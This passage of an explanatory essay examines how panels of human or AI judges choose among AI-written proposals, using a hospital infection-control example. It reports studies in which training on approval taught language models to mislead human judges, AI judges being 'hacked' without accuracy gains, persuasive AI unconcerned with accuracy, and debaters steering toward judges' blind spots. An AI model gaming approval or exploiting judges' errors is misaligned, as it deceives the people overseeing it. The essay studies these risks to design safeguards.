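Perfect judges would also reach an average quality of 2.5, because they would always pick the best of the 100 proposals. Going from 25 judges to an unlimited number raises the average by less than 0.1, while removing the error that the 25 judges share raises it by 0.6.

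The winner's approval of 3.69 is also more than twice its quality of 1.71, because selecting for approval favored shared error just as much as quality. The hospital would expect far too much of the plan even if the panel had chosen sensibly.

So far the AI system has written proposals without learning from the votes. If it trains on the votes, the amount by which judges overrate its proposals may vary more from one proposal to the next. If that raises the variance of shared error from 1 to 4, a panel of 25 would choose a winner with a quality of only 1.1, little better than that of the winner a single judge chose before.

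#### Rare but very large errors

Under normal distributions, choosing from more proposals always improves the winner's quality on average. With 25 judges, the winner would have a quality of 1.0 among ten proposals and 1.7 among 100. This improvement depends on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution.

Suppose instead that judges assess quality perfectly for 98 percent of proposals but overrate the other 2 percent by ten units. With ten proposals, usually none is overrated, and the winner's expected quality is 1.3. With 100, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one is overrated, in which case an overrated proposal nearly always wins. The winner's expected quality falls to 0.8 (own calculations), so the hospital would do better to ask for fewer plans.

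With 1,000 plans the result would improve again, because about 20 would be overrated by the same amount and the panel would pick the best of them. But errors can also have heavy tails, meaning that larger errors become rarer only slowly. If quality follows a normal distribution and the error judges share has a heavy enough tail, the winner among very many proposals wins almost entirely because of its error, so its expected quality falls back towards that of a typical proposal, however many judges vote.

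Nobody has measured which case applies to plans for a hospital ward. A panel's votes aren't enough to tell, because they show only the sum of quality and error.

### Training a model on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested with human judges whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They used reinforcement learning to train two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, with rewards that stood in for human approval. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two AI systems. For the programs, the reward was for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

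The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges could read the passage or run the program. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The last two columns show how often judges approved of wrong outputs:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Before training | After training |
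|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

The rise from 41 to 65 percent is worse for a panel than for a single judge because it crosses one half. If nine judges voted independently and every wrong answer were equally convincing, a majority would approve 29 percent of wrong answers before training and 83 percent after it (own calculation). The panel would go from catching more wrong answers than a single judge to catching fewer, and its approval would then give false confidence.

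#### What a later check found

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) criticizes that study after examining its code. In the question task, the reward models never received the passage, so they could not reward answers for being correct. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, and according to a check by an AI system, 86 to 88 percent of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly and could only learn to sound correct. About a third of the programming tasks were also cut short.

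The critics then repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They ran this test in one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human judges. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems that optimised for users' reactions.

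The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary training misleads people. They still show that human judges approve of more wrong answers when the training signal doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The nine judges on the hospital's panel can't check infection plans, so their votes would be such a signal if the AI system trained on them.

AI judges can cause the same problem. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics, using approval from various AI judges as the reward. Approval rose wherever Wang recorded it, in one case from 57 to 91 percent of answers, but accuracy did not detectably improve in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model improved by about five points.

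### Persuasion without regard to accuracy

AI systems are already better than skilled people at changing minds in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, chatted with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included champions of international debating competitions, who had spent about eight paid hours preparing and earned more if they did well. The AI systems raised agreement by 4.6 points more than these debaters did.

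Agreement with a policy has no right answer, so the experiment doesn't show that people ended up with worse views. Its results on accuracy matter more for panels. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of mind. If the nine judges react the same way, a well-argued plan based on false claims will appeal to all of them, which is the shared error in the model.

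Two results are more reassuring. When the researchers limited the AI system to a human debater's speed and message length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. The effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. A hospital can cap the length of AI-written arguments and, for a decision about what people can accept, ask them again later.

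An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested ways to make language models more persuasive. It covered 19 models, 707 political issues and almost 77,000 participants, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims for accuracy. Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 percent. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

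### Public voting sites

Companies use votes from sites such as Chatbot Arena to compare, train and advertise their models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues note that these votes often come from anonymous, untrained users who may spend a minute on each comparison. Even a very reliable ranking based on such votes may be a poor guide to which answers are right.

Selection can also distort a ranking when every vote is honest. Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest rating. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the published one will be about 15 points too high on average (own calculation). New votes on the chosen version would remove this exaggeration, but not an advantage that comes from a style most users overrate.

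### When debaters can choose the ground

In debate, a second AI system is supposed to expose a false plan. Konstantinos Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argued in a talk called *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that this protection can fail when a judge makes systematic errors, because debaters can steer the argument towards subjects on which that judge reasons badly. He proposed having a jury oversee the debate instead. In his analysis, juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but combining their votes can amplify the error when they share the same biases.

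Suppose each of the nine judges reasons badly about one subject out of ten, and each subject decides one debate in ten. If all nine have the same weak subject, an ordinary debate will mislead the panel about one time in ten, but a debater that can always steer towards that subject could mislead the panel every time. If the nine have different weak subjects, steering towards one of them wins the debater only one vote. But five judges with the same weakness are enough to give the debater a majority, even if the other four don't share it (own example).

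So against a debater that adapts to its judges, the hospital has to find the largest group of judges who share a weakness. The average correlation between judges' errors can be low even when five of them have the same blind spot. The opposing debater may be able to steer the argument back, but Voudouris's analysis doesn't measure how often steering succeeds. The panel experiment by Carro and colleagues can't measure this either, because its debaters did not know what the judges believed.

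*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides some evidence for debate as a training method. It reports that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task properly, when AI systems rather than people gave the feedback.

### Test proposals with known faults

A hospital can add deliberately flawed plans to the ones it shows the panel, without telling the judges or the AI system which plans are flawed. Leike describes a similar method, in which researchers deliberately improve or worsen a model's answer and measure how well people can tell the two versions apart.

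A few such tests prove little, because a panel that catches all of 20 planted faults could still be missing up to about 14 percent of faults of that kind (own calculation, 95 percent confidence). The planted faults also have to resemble the ones that selection lets through. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. It detected deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly, but did little better than guessing on the errors of the model they had trained for approval. The most useful plans for testing a panel may therefore be ones that an earlier panel approved and that later turned out to be wrong.

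The test plans have to stay secret and change often. Otherwise an AI system trained on the votes may learn to avoid only the faults the hospital tests for.

### Fresh judges

Judges who had no part in the selection can correct the exaggeration that comes from individual error. In the model, a single judge gives the proposal they rate highest out of 100 an average approval of 6.1. A second judge of the same kind would give it 2.0, and its true quality is 1.0, so a new judge removes most of the exaggeration. With panels of 25, a new panel lowers approval only from 3.7 to 3.4, because nearly all the error left in a panel's average is shared among judges (own calculations).

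Recruiting judges who tend to be wrong about different things helps more. Suppose the hospital divides the 25 places about equally between two groups, and each group's shared error is unrelated to the other's. The winner's expected quality rises from 1.7 to 1.9, more than an unlimited number of judges from one group could achieve. This assumes that both groups are equally accurate, which the hospital would have to check with test plans.

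If an AI system trains on the panel's votes, the hospital should also keep some judges' votes out of the training data. If approval keeps rising only among the judges whose votes the system trains on, it is probably learning those judges' tastes.

### Checking what happened later

Votes won't reveal an error that the whole panel shares, but the hospital can look for one by recording how strongly the panel approved of each plan and comparing this with what happened after adoption. If the plans with the highest approval regularly fall furthest short of expectations, the panel is selecting for error. Regular disappointment alone doesn't show this, because even a fairly good panel will overrate the proposal it picks from many.

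Carlsmith notes that AI systems are hard to train on such feedback because it is slow and scarce. Several hospitals would also have to pool their results, because one ward sees so few infections. *RLHS* (2025) tries to avoid the wait by simulating the consequences of an AI system's advice, so that people can give feedback with hindsight. The quality of the feedback then depends on the quality of the simulation, and a simulation with the same errors about MRSA as the judges would confirm their mistaken beliefs.

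### Limiting the selection

Finally, the hospital can select less aggressively, for instance by asking for ten plans instead of a hundred or by stopping the AI system's training early. Whether this helps depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal distributions and 25 judges, choosing from ten plans lowers the winner's quality from 1.7 to 1.0, but in the example with rare large errors, the winner's quality rises from 0.8 to 1.3.

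Research on training shows a similar pattern. Wang cites work by Gao and colleagues (2023) on cases in which optimising an imperfect measure first improves the real result and then makes it worse, so there is a best point to stop. Wang's own experiments showed no detectable improvement at the start, so stopping early would only have limited the damage.

Finding the stopping point requires measuring quality independently of the panel's approval. A hospital that can't do this could have the panel choose its ten favourite plans out of a hundred, then pay specialists to examine those ten properly. The panel would still discard some good plans, but the specialists could catch plans that merely look good.

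## Does advice from another AI improve the judges?

A hospital that can't pay specialists could give its nine judges an AI adviser, a second AI system that reads the plans and recommends one. The adviser may draw on trials of antiseptic washing that none of the judges has heard of. But if all nine get the same recommendation, they can all repeat the adviser's mistakes.

### Five judges and one adviser

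Suppose five judges are each right 65 percent of the time and err independently, so their majority vote is right 76.5 percent of the time. The adviser is right 75 percent of the time, more often than any single judge. Each judge adopts the advice with probability f and otherwise votes as before.

When the adviser is right, each judge is right with probability f + (1 − f) × 0.65. When the adviser is wrong, that falls to (1 − f) × 0.65. If f is one half, the two figures are 82.5 and 32.5 percent. A majority of five is then right 95.9 percent of the time after good advice and 19.8 percent after bad advice, which gives 0.75 × 95.9 + 0.25 × 19.8, or 76.9 percent overall. The last column shows what would happen if each judge had a separate adviser, equally accurate and independent of the others (own calculations):

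| Chance that a judge follows the advice | One judge is right | Majority is right, one shared adviser | Majority is right, five separate advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| 25% | 67.5% | 78.1% | 80.2% |
| 50% | 70% | 76.9% | 83.7% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 86.8% |
| 100% | 75% | 75% | 89.6% |

The panel improves a little when judges occasionally follow the shared adviser, but it loses that gain as they follow it more often, because judges who all follow one adviser amount to a single judge. Someone who tested the judges one at a time would miss this loss and conclude that the more they follow the adviser, the better.

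The hospital has to compare the adviser with the whole panel. An adviser that is right 90 percent of the time would improve this panel even if every judge followed it. If the judges are only guessing, as the expert majorities that Wen and colleagues tested may have been, any adviser that beats chance is worth following. The danger is greatest when the adviser is better than each judge but no better than their majority vote.

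### Forty-eight health proposals

In 2024, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested shared advice on real proposals for their paper *The Narrative AI Advantage*. MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises, had received 531 applications to a competition on access to health care, and the researchers picked 48 at random. The screeners who judged them were 72 experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 students and recent graduates. They had to pass or reject each proposal while a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

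MIT Solve's staff regard three of its five criteria as factual: whether a prototype exists, whether the proposal addresses the competition's question, and whether it depends on technology. They regard the other two as matters of judgement: whether the application is complete and understandable, and whether it is good enough to deserve a reviewer's time.

Some proposals came without advice, some with GPT-4's recommendation on each criterion, and some with the recommendation and its reasons. Each screener worked under two of these three conditions. The screeners made 3,002 decisions in total.

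Screeners passed 68 percent of proposals without advice, 62 percent when GPT-4 gave them a bare recommendation, and 57 percent when it also gave reasons. Averaged over both kinds of advice, rejections rose by 9 percentage points. GPT-4 itself passed only 42 percent, because the researchers had made it strict for organisers who wanted to screen out more than half of the applications. The extra rejections therefore reflect how the researchers set up this adviser, and a lenient one might well have raised the pass rate.

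The table shows how often screeners reached the same decision as GPT-4 (calculated from the published estimates):

| GPT-4's recommendation | No advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Reasons did not significantly change how people treated factual rejections, but they raised compliance by about 12 points on matters of judgement. On those proposals, a large majority for passing became a small majority for rejecting. Experts were influenced about as much as non-experts. The one clear exception was advice to pass a proposal, where the reasons mainly swayed non-experts.

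Lane and colleagues stress that the reasons GPT-4 gives are not a record of how it reached its recommendation. It generates both as text, and the reasons can sound convincing whether or not the recommendation is sound.

### Were the extra rejections correct?

The study doesn't show whether the rejected proposals would have failed, because nobody followed them up. As a weaker check, Lane and colleagues had quality ratings from MIT Solve judges, who separately rated the 48 proposals, and compared the ratings of the proposals that screeners passed with those they rejected.

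Proposals that screeners passed received higher feasibility ratings than those they rejected, by 0.26 points without advice, 0.42 with a recommendation and 0.44 with reasons. On innovativeness, the gaps were 0.15, 0.37 and 0.31. Stricter screening alone would hardly change such gaps (own calculation, assuming normally distributed ratings), so the advice brought the screeners' decisions closer to these judges' ratings.

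Still, GPT-4's instructions included examples of MIT Solve's past decisions, and the judges came from the same organisation. GPT-4 may have passed on the organisation's preferences, which is useful to MIT Solve but isn't evidence about which projects improve health. The 3,002 decisions also concern only 48 proposals, so a few unusual proposals could have a large effect on the results.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, concludes that both kinds of advice beat unaided screening, but that adding reasons did not improve quality further. It also warns that reasons may lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential. In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave figures for cases where GPT-4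 rejected a proposal that experts had rated well. Screeners overruled GPT-4 about 80 percent of the time if they saw only the recommendation, and about 40 percent if they also saw reasons.

That difference matters for MIT Solve's normal process, in which two screeners judge each proposal separately and discuss it only if they disagree. If each screener overrules advice to reject a good proposal 80 percent of the time, both will follow the advice in 4 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.2), and the proposal will be rejected without discussion. If each overrules it only 40 percent of the time, this will happen in 36 percent of cases (0.6 × 0.6; own calculation). Giving both screeners the same advice makes the second less likely to catch the first one's mistakes.

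The AI's reasons may also have helped screeners reject weak proposals. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of what seems to be a newer version of the study, reports that when the AI gave reasons, screeners passed fewer proposals that four experts would have rejected, but rejected substantially more that the experts would have passed. An organisation that mainly fears wasting money might accept that trade-off, but one looking for rare good ideas probably shouldn't.

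AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that wrong AI predictions also tend to make human experts perform worse in more dangerous work.

### How good are AI judges as advisers?

Two large comparisons from 2026 measure how closely AI judges agree with people, though not how often either is right.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate AI-written hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers. The 6,749 participants returned 25,139 sets of ratings, covering novelty, feasibility and the probability that the hypothesis was true. Three AI judges rated hypotheses on the same scales, and none correlated above 0.35 with the scientists on any scale.

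The AI judges' scores bunched in the upper middle of the nine-point scale, so their advice would give a panel little help in choosing between proposals. Telling the models to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33.

Bao and colleagues improved a 14-billion-parameter model's predictions by training it on the scientists' ratings. On new pairs of biology hypotheses, it then picked the one the scientist had found more novel 69 percent of the time. For comparison, two reviewers of the same conference papers preferred the same paper in 61 percent of pairs. But the model was trained to match the preferences of scientists, who favored hypotheses that resembled their own. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so an adviser trained this way might only strengthen a bias the judges already share.

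Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, compared four AI judges with a human panel on 70 one-page research proposals. Thirty-five student teams had each written a first draft and a revised version. People and models gave scores from 1 to 5 and ranked the proposals that addressed the same question:

| Judge | Average distance from the panel's score | Average score above or below the panel's | Picked the same best proposal | Put pairs in the same order |
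|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 0.57 | not reported | 70% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | +0.23 | 55% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | +0.03 | 50% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | −0.83 | 60% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.58 | +0.34 | 30% | 60% |

Qwen's scores were about as close to the panel's as a human reviewer's were, but it was poor at identifying which proposal the panel preferred. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored proposals far too low, although it picked the panel's favourite more often than the other models did.

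Each reviewer's own judgements count towards the panel's, as in the study by Wen and colleagues, and this raises the human reviewer's score in the table. There are also only 20 research questions, so the gap between 55 and 70 percent is only three questions.

AI judges vary in how generous they are. The ones that marked academic papers, described earlier, were much too generous. Among the four here, two were lenient, one was close to the panel and one was harsh, and GPT-4 was strict at MIT Solve because it was instructed to be. Organisers therefore have to test the particular model and instructions they plan to use.

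GPT-4.1 also seemed to favour proposals written with AI help. It gave them 3.90 points on average and the others 3.76, while the human panel gave both groups 3.61. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference between GPT-4.1 and the panel falls just short of statistical significance when each proposal counts once (p = 0.059), and the two groups addressed the same question in only one case out of 20. Such a preference wouldn't affect the hospital's choice between two AI-written plans, but it could matter if the panel compares them with the present routine or with a plan the nurses wrote themselves.

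### Giving the AI a vote instead

An adviser changes what people vote for. The hospital could instead hide the AI system's recommendation from the judges and count it as a separate vote.

If the five judges in the first example vote without seeing the AI adviser's recommendation, and the adviser then gets two votes of its own, the combined verdict is right 81.7 percent of the time (own calculation). Showing the judges the same recommendation beforehand never raised the panel's accuracy above about 78 percent. With separate votes, a wrong recommendation accounts for two of the seven votes, so four of the five judges can still overrule it.

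Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, propose crowds that mix people and language models as a way to reduce bias. The earlier formula for correlated errors shows when mixing can pay off. Suppose a person's estimates are typically off by 2 units and a model's by only 1, but the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8 with one another and the people's only 0.2 (own example):

| Crowd | Typical error of the average |
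|---|---|
| 10 models | 0.91 |
| 20 models | 0.90 |
| 20 people | 0.98 |
| 10 models and 10 people | 0.70 |

Adding ten more models barely reduces the error, while adding ten people cuts it by nearly a quarter, even though each person is much less accurate than a model. This example assumes that the models' errors are unrelated to the people's. Language models learn from what people write, so they probably share some human misconceptions. In this example, the mixed crowd has a lower error than 20 models as long as the correlation between the models' average error and the people's is below about 0.7.

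### Keeping the judges independent

If the hospital wants its judges to see advice, it can try to preserve some of their independence. Lane and colleagues suggest several ways to do this but did not test them.

Some MIT Solve screeners asked in interviews to judge proposals before seeing the advice. The main drawback is the extra time it takes. Recording a first vote doesn't stop people from following the advice afterwards, just as recording a first estimate didn't stop the Zurich students' estimates from converging. But it gives the hospital a set of votes that the adviser couldn't influence.

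Those votes also show where more checking is needed. In the example with five judges, the unaided majority and the adviser agree in 63 percent of cases. The majority is right 91 percent of the time when they agree but only 52 percent of the time when they disagree (own calculations), so a specialist's time would help most on the disagreements. Disagreement is a less useful signal if the same things mislead both the judges and the adviser, such as a long list of references.

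The last column of the first table shows how much giving different judges different AI advisers could achieve, but real AI systems don't err independently. Buying advisers from different companies may not help much. Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company produced more similar hypotheses than models from different companies, and suggest that developers' methods and training data have converged. They studied how models write ideas, not how they judge them, so the hospital should check how often its candidate advisers are wrong on the same test questions.

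A simpler option is to advise only some of the judges. If judges always follow the adviser, advising three out of five lets it decide every vote, and the panel is right 75 percent of the time. Advising only two raises the panel's accuracy to 78.7 percent (own calculation), because the other three judges can still outvote those two.

**Advice limited to facts that judges can check.** Lane and colleagues suggest using AI to filter proposals on factual criteria and letting people decide matters of judgement, with AI only in a supporting role. Their results give this some support, since GPT-4's reasons added to its influence only on matters of judgement. But screeners readily followed its factual rejections even without reasons, and those rejections can also be wrong.

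The hospital's adviser could answer questions such as "Which trials have compared isolation with washing?" without naming a preferred plan, and quote the passage that supports each answer so the judges can check it. Accurate answers can still mislead the judges if the adviser leaves out inconvenient facts. The freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in wrong answers as they researched them. The hospital could reduce the risk of misleading the judges by asking the adviser for the best evidence for and against each plan.

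Recording votes first is the easiest of these safeguards to rely on, because it works even if the hospital doesn't know how accurate the adviser is. The other two depend on whether different advisers make different mistakes and whether the judges check the facts they are given, both of which the hospital would have to test.
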